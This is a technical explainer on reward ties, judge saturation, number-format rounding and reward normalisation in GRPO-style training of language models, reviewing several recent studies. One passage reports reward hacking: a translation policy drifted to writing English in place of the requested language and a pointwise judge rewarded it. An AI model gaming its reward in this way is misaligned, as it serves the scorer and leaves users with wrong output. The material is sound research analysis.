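| 0.7 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | <0.1% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 98% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one pass and one failure, but they do not change the tie rate. With $p = 0.9$, a group of 64 answers almost always contains both, but on average 82 percent of its pairs still tie.

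The formula applies to a single prompt. Using the average pass rate of a whole training set in it underestimates the share of uniform groups, because prompts differ in difficulty. For example, a policy that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has an average pass rate of 50 percent, but all of its groups are uniform.

Real training sets can approach saturation. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. Its average accuracy was 82.6 percent. If every problem had that pass rate, fewer than 5 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain only identical scores. But the model solved 2,455 of the problems, about a third, in all 128 attempts, and another 2,147 between 121 and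 127 times.

### What filtering saves and what it costs

A common response is to drop groups whose answers all get the same score. DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

Uniform groups add nothing to the reward-driven gradient, so replacing them doesn't change its expected direction. Replacing them does make the average gradient larger and less noisy, because more of the groups in each batch contribute. If a fraction $u$ of groups is uniform, the trainer must sample $1/(1-u)$ groups for each one it keeps. With eight answers per group, that is 1.8 groups at $p = 0.9$ and 13 at $p = 0.99$, so filtering requires more sampling as the policy improves. In GRPO, discarding a group also discards the KL penalty on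 that prompt.

Filtering can't recover what the policy could still learn from prompts it nearly always solves. Kim and colleagues tried to recover it using the 2,147 problems that their model had failed at least once but no more than seven times. They took one wrong solution to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model reached the right answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. Ordinary training on the same problems raised it to only 40.7 percent, while training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that informative failures still exist on problems the model nearly always solves, but that ordinary sampling seldom finds them.

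Groups of answers with identical scores provide no training signal only because the trainer compares each answer with the group's own mean. If PPO's value network predicted 0.9 for a prompt on which all eight answers score 1, each answer would have a small positive advantage. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the baseline to the higher of the group mean and a fixed correctness threshold. If eight failed answers all score −1 and the threshold is 0, each has an advantage of −1. However, the researchers discarded groups with identical scores in their experiments.

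### Rounding in number formats

Reward models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are 1/128 (about 0.008) apart. The gap doubles at each power of two, reaching 0.125 between 16 and 32.

Training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so one model may centre its scores near 1 and another near 21. In the compressed version of Group A, scores run from 1.428 for the best answer to 1.358 for the worst. When these are rounded to bfloat16, good, fair and poor answers still have different scores. Adding 20 to every score before rounding doesn't change the differences between them, but all eight then round to 21.375, which makes the group uniform. Subtracting the 20 after rounding doesn't restore the differences.

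The same shift would round all of Group B to 22 and remove gaps that should not exist, because rounding affects real and false differences in the same way. A 32-bit format avoids the problem, since its values between 16 and 32 are only about two millionths apart. But the reward model must compute the score in that format, because converting a score after it has been rounded does not restore the lost differences.

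### Judges that give most answers the top mark

Prompted judges produce many ties even when the scale has many levels. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in machine translation, with two large language models as judges. The judges scored translations either one at a time (*pointwise* scoring) or after seeing all the candidate translations of a text together, comparing them and ranking them (*group* scoring). The table gives the saturation rate, the share of translations that received the highest score allowed, as a range over seven datasets.

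| Judge | Scored one at a time | Scored as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

If a judge gives the top mark to 64 percent of a policy's answers to a prompt, two randomly chosen answers both get it 41 percent of the time, and four all get it 17 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the inflated marks. A judge that scores a translation alone has no better wording to compare it with. It may also miss a serious error in a fluent sentence, when the same error would be easier to notice next to a correct translation.

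Group scoring also improved the order of the scores. A pair counted as correct only if the judge reproduced the true order or the true tie. Averaged over the datasets with outside reference rankings, accuracy rose from 56 percent with pointwise scoring to 70 percent with group scoring for Gemini, and from 52 to 68 percent for DeepSeek. The gain was largest on a set of texts full of idioms, slang and technical terms, where Gemini went from 51 to 89 percent. Each pair in that set consists of an expert's translation and a machine's, and the expert's always counts as better. Gemini's 49 percent error rate with pointwise scoring therefore includes any ties, as well as pairs where it preferred the machine's translation.

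Running such large judges inside a training loop is too slow and expensive, so Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), to score groups of two to four translations. They first trained it to imitate Gemini's group judgments on Chinese and English texts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the share of pairs it ranked correctly, including ties, and for score gaps that matched Gemini's. An exact match earned full credit, a gap off by one point earned 0.6, and a gap off by two earned 0.2.

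GRRM's average ranking accuracy was 64 percent, against 49 percent for a pointwise judge trained from the same base model. A Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives continuous scores without written reasoning, reached 62 percent, so it had most of the same advantage over pointwise judging. On the difficult texts, however, GRRM reached 74 percent and the Bradley-Terry model 59 percent.

The team then used these scorers as rewards in GRPO, with four translations per group. Rewards from the pointwise judge came close to the ceiling early in training, while GRRM's rose more gradually and kept fluctuating. The reward curves alone are weak evidence, because GRRM scores translations relative to their group, so its average score may not approach the ceiling even if every translation improves. The quality of the trained policies is more informative, and the table shows how a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b,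 marked them out of 100 on general translation benchmarks.

| Reward used in GRPO | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| BLEURT, an automatic translation metric | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

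The collapse under the pointwise judge is reward hacking. The policy often wrote English when the task called for another language, and the judge rewarded it. The policy must have drifted toward English while the scores still differed, because a group of responses with the same score doesn't move the policy. Saturation therefore can't be the whole explanation, though once nearly every response received the maximum score, the scores could have done little to correct the drift. The Bradley-Terry model, which has no maximum score, led to the same fault in a milder form.

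Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when translations are scored as a group, the best of four bad ones may still get a high score. Any comparison with the group mean has a similar effect. In one early batch of ordinary GRPO training that Garg and colleagues examined, 18 percent of the answers failed but still had a positive advantage. One of these scored −1 in a group that averaged −1.125.

GRRM also uses finer details to score translations when those in a group are close in quality. This helps when small differences in style are real. In a group like Group B, it could lead GRRM to give different scores to equally good answers, unless the model has learned to score them as ties.

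### Rubrics that the policy outgrows

A rubric that separates a policy's early answers well may separate its later ones badly, because the policy learns to satisfy every criterion. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked this in the language model Qwen3-8B, which both answered prompts and wrote the rubrics for them. A smaller, fixed model graded the answers with those rubrics.

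The first experiment followed an existing method, EvoLM, which alternates between training the answers and training the rubrics in phases of fixed length. On the same 100 prompts, the share of uniform groups was 32 percent at step 200, 27, 27 and 29 percent at the next three checkpoints, and 44 percent at step 1,000. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

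The jump at the end is consistent with the policy having improved beyond what its rubrics could measure, but the evidence comes from 100 prompts at a single checkpoint. The share of rubrics in a valid format also fell from 95 to 82 percent between steps 800 and 1,000, so worse rubrics may have contributed to the jump.

Their own method, RACE, changes the timing and the data of rubric training:

1. The trainer flags a group if the standard deviation of its scores is very low (at first, 0.03 or less) or its tie rate is high (at first, 70 percent or more).
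2. If the answers in a flagged group are nearly the same in wording and meaning, the trainer discards the group.
3. If the answers differ, the trainer blames the rubric. It leaves the group out of the policy update and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
4. When high, tightly packed scores persist across many groups, training switches to the rubrics. A new rubric earns a reward for putting the stored high scorer further above the low scorer.

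The share of uniform groups stayed fairly stable during RACE training, at 24 percent near the start and 22 percent near the end, but the average standard deviation within groups still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. Almost all of the saturation was at the top of the scale. Every answer scored 0.8 or above in 95.5 percent of the uniform groups, and 0.2 or below in only 2.2 percent.

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. When Chen and colleagues included the flagged groups in the policy updates again, the average fell to 70.8. The nearly uniform groups probably caused that drop, since strictly uniform groups have zero advantage. RACE divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny score gaps produce full-sized updates.

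The flagging rule can also exclude useful groups. If seven answers tie and the eighth clearly fails, the failure is a useful signal, but 21 of the 28 pairs (75 percent) tie, so the trainer would leave the group out under the initial threshold.

The reward for new rubrics measures how far apart two answers are in the direction that the old rubric preferred, without any check that the preferred answer is better. If the old scores were equal, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better. Near-ties were only about 5 percent of the cases in the team's diagnostics, but in the other cases a new rubric can still earn reward by widening the gap in favor of an answer that the old rubric wrongly preferred. There is some evidence that the rubrics improved anyway, since RACE's rubrics reached 49.2 percent accuracy on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0 percent for EvoLM's.

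### When a judge's score is constant

Developers sometimes add a judge's score to a pass/fail reward to break ties. Let answer $i$ receive $r_i = v_i + \lambda j_i$, where $v_i$ is the rule's score, $j_i$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is the judge's weight. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score $c$, the term $\lambda c$ cancels when the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward. The advantage is then $v_i - \bar v$ for any $c$ and $\lambda$, where $\bar v$ is the group's mean score from the rule. If every answer passes and the judge is saturated, all the advantages are therefore zero.

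The reverse case, where all the answers pass but the judge's scores differ, can do more harm. The advantage is then $\lambda(j_i - \bar j)$, so the judge's scores alone determine which answers gain probability. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ keeps the judge's influence small only if the trainer skips that division.

A judge's score that multiplies another term behaves differently. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a planner whose written reasoning goes to a second, fixed model, which produces the final answer. The planner's reward is

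$$0.5\,v + 0.5\,j\,u,$$

where $v$ scores the final answer, $j$ is a reward model's score for the reasoning, and $u$ is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. If $j$ is always $c$, the reward becomes $0.5v + 0.5cu$. The constant now sets the weight of $u$, but it still adds no information about which reasoning is better. With this reward, Han and colleagues improved average results on code benchmarks by 2.0 to 2.6 points over training on $v$ alone. That comparison adds $j$ and $u$ together, so it doesn't show how much the reward model's distinctions were worth.

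### How many levels should a score have?

If ties waste information, a scale with more levels should help. Three studies tested this and got three different results.

Zhang and colleagues had a judge score each criterion in a rubric either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward was a weighted average over the criteria. They trained two small policies with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and two different judges, and tested them on four medical and scientific benchmarks. Compared with true-or-false scoring, the 0-to-10 ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings and the share of uniform groups in seven.

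Ratings also gave the higher average test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did so in seven of the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of the eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. One of the clearest gains was on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, where one policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589. GPT-OSS-120B, which graded these tests, is from the same model family as the stronger judge, so it may have favoured policies that had learned that judge's preferences.

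The better results did not come from more accurate judgments. With the stronger judge, ratings agreed with majority-vote labels from three larger models less often than true/false verdicts did. But those labels record only whether an answer meets a criterion, so they can't be used to check the finer distinctions that ratings add, such as a 7 for one satisfactory answer and a 9 for another. When Zhang and colleagues asked the judge the same question several times, ratings were more repeatable than verdicts in seven of eight settings.

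Garg and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a policy to grade solutions. The policy reads a problem with one right and one wrong solution and rates both, and its reward depends on how far it rates the right solution above the wrong one. They compared ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with whole numbers from 0 to 10. In the training domain, the policy's average accuracy over 16 attempts was 56 percent with the four-point scale and 37 percent with the longer one. In the other domain, it was 53 and 50 percent. The share of problems judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts was 83 percent with the four-point scale and 85 percent with the longer one in the training domain, and the same with both scales in the other domain.

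Garg and colleagues suggest that the longer scale results in small amounts of partial credit that produce weak gradients. The experiment can't isolate that effect because the policy itself outputs the ratings, so changing the scale changed the task as well as the reward.

Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, computed rewards with a formula instead of a judge. Their policy reads an instruction and a screenshot and predicts where to click, and the reward depends on the distance between the click and the edge of the target. With 2, 4, 6 and 8 reward levels, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8 percent. The test was small and used a preliminary model with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning added only one or two points to the final models, so there was little room for the choice of reward to matter.

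The team had also tried a continuous reward, equal to 1 minus the distance from the click to the target as a fraction of the largest possible distance. It worked worse than a pass/fail reward, which they attribute to weak gradients. Under this formula, every click inside the target scores 1, and if the largest possible distance is 2,000 pixels, a click that misses by 20 pixels scores 0.99. Near misses were common among the model's errors, so the reward was nearly saturated for many of them even though it had unlimited levels.

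### What could reconcile these results

No study varied the number of levels, the judge's noise and the training algorithm separately, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Noise in the judge's ratings probably affects how much extra score levels help. Suppose a rating on a ten-point range equals the answer's quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Rounding to steps of width $w$ adds an error with a variance of about $w^2/12$. The total error variance is then 1.93 with four evenly spaced levels, 1.08 with eleven and 1.00 with 101. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points instead, the three figures are 9.93, 9.08 and 9.00. Extra levels therefore help up to a point when the judge is consistent, but mostly break ties at random when the judge is noisy.

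This is consistent with the gap between Zhang and colleagues' two judges. It doesn't explain why the longer scale performed so much worse in Garg and colleagues' work, because finer rounding never increases the error in this simple model. Four options may simply be easier to learn for a policy that must produce its own ratings.

How much finer scores can help depends on both group size and pass rate. With eight answers per group and a pass rate near one half, a pass/fail reward gives every answer the same score in fewer than 1 percent of groups. Such groups provide no training signal, so finer scores could restore one in only those few. At a pass rate of 0.9, they could restore one in up to 43 percent of groups. Zhang and colleagues and Feizi and colleagues both used groups of eight, so group size alone can't explain their different results, but the difficulty of their prompts might.

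The two studies also differ in normalisation. Feizi and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a group whose rewards differ only slightly produces a small update. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which makes the advantages in such a group typically as large as those in a group with clear passes and failures. Extra reward levels therefore have more influence under GRPO, whether they reflect quality or noise.

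The benchmarks may matter as much as the training. Feizi and colleagues scored each click as right or wrong, which is exactly what a two-level reward measures. Zhang and colleagues graded answers by how well they met many criteria, so finer distinctions in the reward can help on their test. An experimenter could separate these explanations by collecting fine-grained ratings from one judge, rounding them to two, four or eleven levels before they reach the trainer, and keeping everything else the same.

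## What normalising rewards changes and what it amplifies

When scores differ but lie close together, a trainer can enlarge the gaps between the scores by dividing them by a measure of the scores' spread, as GRPO does by default. This speeds up learning from both real differences in quality and scoring errors.

### Four choices of divisor

Suppose the trainer always subtracts the group's mean reward. It can use the result as the advantage without dividing, or it can first divide by one of three standard deviations:

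- The *running deviation* summarises the rewards of many past batches and changes slowly.
- The *batch deviation* covers all answers in the current batch, which usually come from dozens of prompts.
- The *group deviation* covers only the answers to one prompt.

Trainers that use a running deviation often also subtract a running mean, which cancels if they then subtract the group's own mean. The four choices cancel different changes to the scores.

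| Divisor | Constant added to one prompt's scores | All scores multiplied by one constant | One prompt's scores multiplied by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cancels | Remains | Remains |
| Running deviation | Cancels | Cancels after a delay | Remains |
| Batch deviation | Cancels | Cancels | Mostly remains |
| Group deviation | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |

If every score $r$ in a group becomes $ar + c$ with a positive $a$, the centred scores and the group deviation are both multiplied by $a$, so the advantages stay the same. With only two answers per prompt, dividing by the group deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whenever the scores differ, so the advantages show only which answer scored higher. In larger groups, a change that stretches some gaps more than others still affects the advantages, unless the trainer replaces scores with ranks.

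The batch row assumes that the trainer centres each group before computing the deviation. Some trainers compute it from the raw scores instead, so each prompt's arbitrary zero point affects the divisor. In a batch of Groups A and B, adding 20 to all of B's scores would raise the raw deviation from 0.57 to 10.3. Every advantage would shrink to an eighteenth of its size, even though the gaps within each group stayed the same.

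### Groups A and B after the division

Group A, which has good, fair and poor answers, has a deviation of 0.687, while Group B, whose eight answers are equally good, has a deviation of 0.027. The table gives the advantage of the top-scoring answer in each group.

| Divisor | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Batch deviation of the two groups together (0.486) | 1.44 | 0.08 |
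| Group deviation (0.687 and 0.027) | 1.02 | 1.46 |

If the advantages are left undivided, or divided by the same number in both groups, the top answer in A gets 17.5 times the advantage of the top answer in B. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation gives B's top answer the larger advantage, although it is no better than the other seven answers in B. The squared advantages then sum to eight in both groups, as they do in any group of eight whose scores aren't all equal.

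In the toy policy that moves each logit by its advantage, the probability of Group B's top answer rises from 12.5 to 34.3 percent, and that of its bottom answer falls to 1.8 percent. Without the division, they end at 13.0 and 12.0 percent. The division also helps Group A, whose four good answers reach a combined 84 percent instead of 76.

Dividing by the batch deviation keeps B's advantages small only because A is in the same batch. If every group had rewards like B's, the batch deviation would also be 0.027, and the top answer would again get an advantage of 1.46. That could happen late in training, when a policy's answers have become similar. A running deviation would delay the effect but not prevent it.

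### What the division repairs

In the compressed version of Group A, whose gaps are 25 times smaller, the toy update raised the good answers only from 50 to 51.2 percent. Dividing the rewards by the group's deviation exactly undoes the compression, and the good answers reach 84 percent again. But compressed A and Group B have almost the same deviation, so a trainer can't use it to tell which group's gaps should be enlarged.

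The policy with two answers shows the gain in speed. As before, $p$ is the probability of the better answer and $D$ is the score gap. The last two columns give the time $p$ takes to rise by 0.4, and the final column assumes that the trainer knows the exact standard deviation of the scores, $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| $p$ at the start | Score gap $D$ | Time without division | Time with group deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
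| 0.5 | 1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 664 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 53 | 9.5 |

The times in both columns depend on the learning rate, so they are comparable only within a column. With normalisation, the size of the gap $D$ no longer matters, because it appears in both the centred reward and the divisor and cancels. Normalisation also makes learning from a rare good answer less slow relative to the other cases.

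Dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation puts different prompts' scores on a similar scale. This would undo most of the damage in the experiment where Razin and colleagues shrank an accurate reward model's scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. It also helps when a training set mixes scorers with different units, such as the fraction of tests passed on code prompts and marks out of ten on essays.

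### Adam and the KL penalty

Even when rewards aren't normalised, their overall scale has little effect on the size of the training steps, because Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both the average and the square root by ten, so their ratio stays the same. But Adam doesn't equalise the influence of different prompts within a batch.

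The scale of the rewards matters when training includes a KL penalty, because dividing the rewards by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $s$. With a batch deviation of 0.486, a coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.024. If the deviation later falls to 0.027, the same coefficient acts like 0.0014, so the penalty weakens as the scores lose their spread. This applies when the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO. A trainer that subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing rescales both together, so their relative weight stays the same.

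Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each prompt its own effective KL penalty. In the two-answer case with $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.01 without the division ended with the preferred answer at 55 percent. With the division and groups of eight, reward and penalty balance only when the logit difference has shifted by about $\sqrt{7}/\beta = 53$, whether the gap is 1 or 0.01, and the policy then gives the preferred answer practically every time. If the gap of 0.01 was a scoring error, the division removes the limit that the KL penalty would have placed on its effect.

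### How noise enters a normalised update

A simple model makes the problem with Group B precise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the answer's true utility and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards in a group is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. Division by the deviation sets the total to 1, of which noise makes up the share $\tau^2/(\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$.

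If the answers within each quality level of Group A are equally good, the differences between their scores are errors. These errors have a deviation of 0.043, which is larger than the 0.027 in Group B. After the division, however, the deviation of the errors is 0.06 in A and 1 in B.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language models that act over several turns, derive what this does to the gradient. For $K$ sampled answers, the expected squared error of the normalised gradient estimate $\hat g$ satisfies

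$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2 .$$

For a fixed amount of noise, this minimum error is inversely proportional to the reward variance. The error has a limit, because $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ includes $\tau^2$ and so the ratio $\tau^2/\mathrm{Var}(r)$ can't exceed 1. This ratio is about 0.004 for Group A and 1 for Group B.

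Dividing by a known deviation scales a prompt's useful gradient and its noise equally, so the prompt's own signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The harm comes from giving the prompt more weight in the batch. Wang and colleagues also prove that the signal-to-noise ratio is at most $\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}/\tau$. Because $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is at least $\tau^2$, this limit is at least $\sqrt{K}$, so we can't use it to show that noise dominates. Replacing $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ with $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ gives a tighter limit, which is zero for Group B.

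Both analyses assume noise that averages to zero for each answer. If a reward model always adds 0.04 for a certain phrase, that error would count as signal in the formulas, and the policy would steadily learn to use the phrase.

Wang and colleagues leave out prompts with low reward variance instead of changing the divisor. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, this raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 17 to 38 percent. In a further comparison, training on the highest-variance groups reached 44 percent, and training on the lowest-variance groups reached 29 percent. Even training on the lowest-variance groups beat the unfiltered run, which collapsed during training, so choosing high-variance groups can't explain the whole gain.

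### Removing the division in practice

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight answers per prompt and scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Their method, DARLING, multiplies the quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs in meaning from the others in its group. They trained with and without the division on plain quality scores, DARLING's reward, and a simpler reward that measures diversity by counting unusual word sequences. Each cell shows the result with the division, then without it.

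| Reward | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6% | 61.1 → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity of wording | 48.5 → 53.8% | 65.3 → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × diversity of meaning | 51.6 → 55.2% | 69.7 → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine results improved without the division. On competition mathematics, where a rule gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, removing the division changed almost nothing. The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base was 23.4 percent with the division and 23.5 percent without it.

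Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to noise, which affects the reward model's scores but not the mathematics checker's. They did not measure the noise, and the two tests also differ in task and model. Another reason to expect little change with pass/fail rewards is that their deviation varies little between mixed groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a mixed group of eight such rewards, the largest possible deviation is only 1.51 times the smallest. Group deviation can therefore change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most that factor, even if the checker makes mistakes, whereas it changes the relative weight of Groups A and B by a factor of 25.

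*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains on writing and instruction-following tasks, combining rubric scores, an overall mark and automatic checks into a reward between 0 and 1. It calculates advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward and multiplying by six, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. This is equivalent to using a standard deviation of one sixth for every group. A group whose actual standard deviation is a tenth of that gets advantages a tenth as large as under standard GRPO.

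In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose faster and peaked higher than with group deviation. Weng and colleagues call the experiment diagnostic because it used a different judge from their main runs. It also measured success by the training reward, which a policy can raise by exploiting the judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their benchmarks did not use the reward model that trained the policy.

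### Pass/fail rewards and Dr. GRPO

With pass/fail rewards, the argument over the division is mainly about which prompts deserve weight. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) work out the update exactly. Suppose $k$ of $G$ answers pass, and let $\Delta$ be the average direction that makes a passing answer more likely minus the average direction that makes a failing one more likely. The centred rewards are $1 - k/G$ for passes and $-k/G$ for failures. Averaged over the group, they give the update

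$$\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\Delta = \sigma^2\,\Delta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the group deviation. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves $\sigma\,\Delta$.

Evenly split groups therefore still get larger updates than hard prompts after the division, because they have the largest $\sigma$, but the difference is smaller. For a group of eight with one pass, the division raises the factor in front of $\Delta$ from 44 percent to 66 percent of its value for an even split.

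Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards also changes the goal of training. In the limit of large groups, the expected update raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain in success rate counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt with $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$ as on one with $p = 0.5$.

Liu and colleagues object to this weighting and published a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") in 2025. Bay and Yearick report that Liu's group calls the weighting a question-level difficulty bias and removes both the division and a separate normalisation by answer length. The objection is sound if a developer wants the highest average accuracy, because a gain of one percentage point should then count the same on every prompt.

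The argument for dividing by $\sigma$ is that rare successes on hard prompts teach the policy something it can't yet do reliably, but have little influence without the division. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 independent prompts, each with a single adjustable number, and groups of eight. After 150 steps, the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached a mean success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. Since $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for pass/fail rewards, the division also at least doubles every update, so larger steps may explain part of the gap. In a real language model, prompts also share weights, so progress on one can help or hurt another.

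The division favours nearly solved prompts as much as nearly unsolved ones, so this argument covers only half of its effect. How much the extra weight matters depends on the data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent receive 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because all eight answers to such a problem often receive the same reward, in which case the group contributes nothing.

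### When small gaps are real

Group deviation did better in a task where small score differences carry information. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films to Reddit users who had asked for suggestions. For each request, the model writes eight lists of 20 titles. The trainer rewards titles that people had suggested in reply, and compares the lists position by position. The table shows the average percentage of a replier's suggestions that appear in the list from a trained model with 2 billion parameters.

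| Reward for a title | Batch deviation | Group deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly drawn replier named it | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| 1 if any replier named it | 21.8 | 22.5 |
| Share of repliers who named it | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Normalising by group deviation gave higher results with all three rewards, though not in every setting. With larger models, it made no difference for the reward based on any replier. For the reward based on one drawn replier, it gave the higher result in six of ten combinations of model and dataset.

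The reward based on shares should be the most vulnerable to dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one list has a title at some position that one of 40 people named, and the other seven lists have no hit there, the rewards are 1/40 and seven zeros. After the division, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the title. Training on this reward diverged in one run with a different model and no control on list length, and the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. With length control, the 2-billion-parameter policy trained normally.

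One reason is that dividing by the group deviation makes the two pooled rewards almost the same. The division removes constant factors, and at the start of training the rewards differed by more than a constant factor in only 5.8 percent of the comparisons between lists. The other reason is that the enlarged gaps were mostly correct, because a title that one person suggested is a real match to the request and the test counts it as one, while Group B has nothing comparable.

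### Judges that change their minds

Prompted judges produce the kind of random noise that the formulas assume. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter judge rate eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, scoring every answer 16 times. The median agreement between the 16 rankings of the same answers was 0.61, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

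Such noise can reverse an update as well as enlarge it. Dividing the advantage by a positive number cannot correct the reversal, because it leaves the sign unchanged. For each of 100 prompts with checkable constraints, Weng and colleagues had their judge rescore the same 16 answers ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign in 18.6 percent of cases. That fell to 11.8 percent when the reward included automatic checks.

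A noisy score can also distort the advantages of other answers in its group, because it affects the group's mean and deviation. ODRPO is meant to limit this by splitting each score into pass/fail tests of whether the answer scored at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It centres and normalises the results for each threshold separately, then adds them up. The tested versions give more weight to higher thresholds and to thresholds that about half of the answers pass. One version also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median.

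Suppose four answers score 8, three score 7, and the judge mistakenly gives the eighth answer a 1. Under GRPO, the difference between the advantages of an 8 and a 7 is 17 percent of the size of the misjudged answer's advantage. Splitting the scores into equally weighted thresholds lowers this to 12 percent, because the mistaken 1 fails seven of them. ODRPO's simpler weighting raises it to 30 percent, so the protection in this example comes from the weighting rather than the split.

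Near-ties remain a problem. If seven answers score 8 and one scores 9, only the threshold at 9 separates them. Normalising that threshold by its standard deviation gives the top answer an advantage of 2.65 before any weighting, the same as in GRPO.

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with two versions of ODRPO. The average score over three benchmarks for factual grounding, general helpfulness and instruction following was 46.9 percent with GRPO, and 47.5 and 48.1 percent with the two versions of ODRPO. The gains are small, and these results don't separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the weights.

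### Choosing a divisor

Dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation makes sense when the scale of the scores varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, and when the score gaps within a group are mostly reliable. If the scale varies only between tasks, dividing by one standard deviation per task removes the difference without enlarging the small gaps in every group of nearly tied scores.

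For pass/fail rewards from a dependable checker, it matters less whether the division is kept. Removing it suits a developer who wants the highest average accuracy. A developer who wants rare successes to carry more weight can keep it, but rare failures will then carry the same extra weight.

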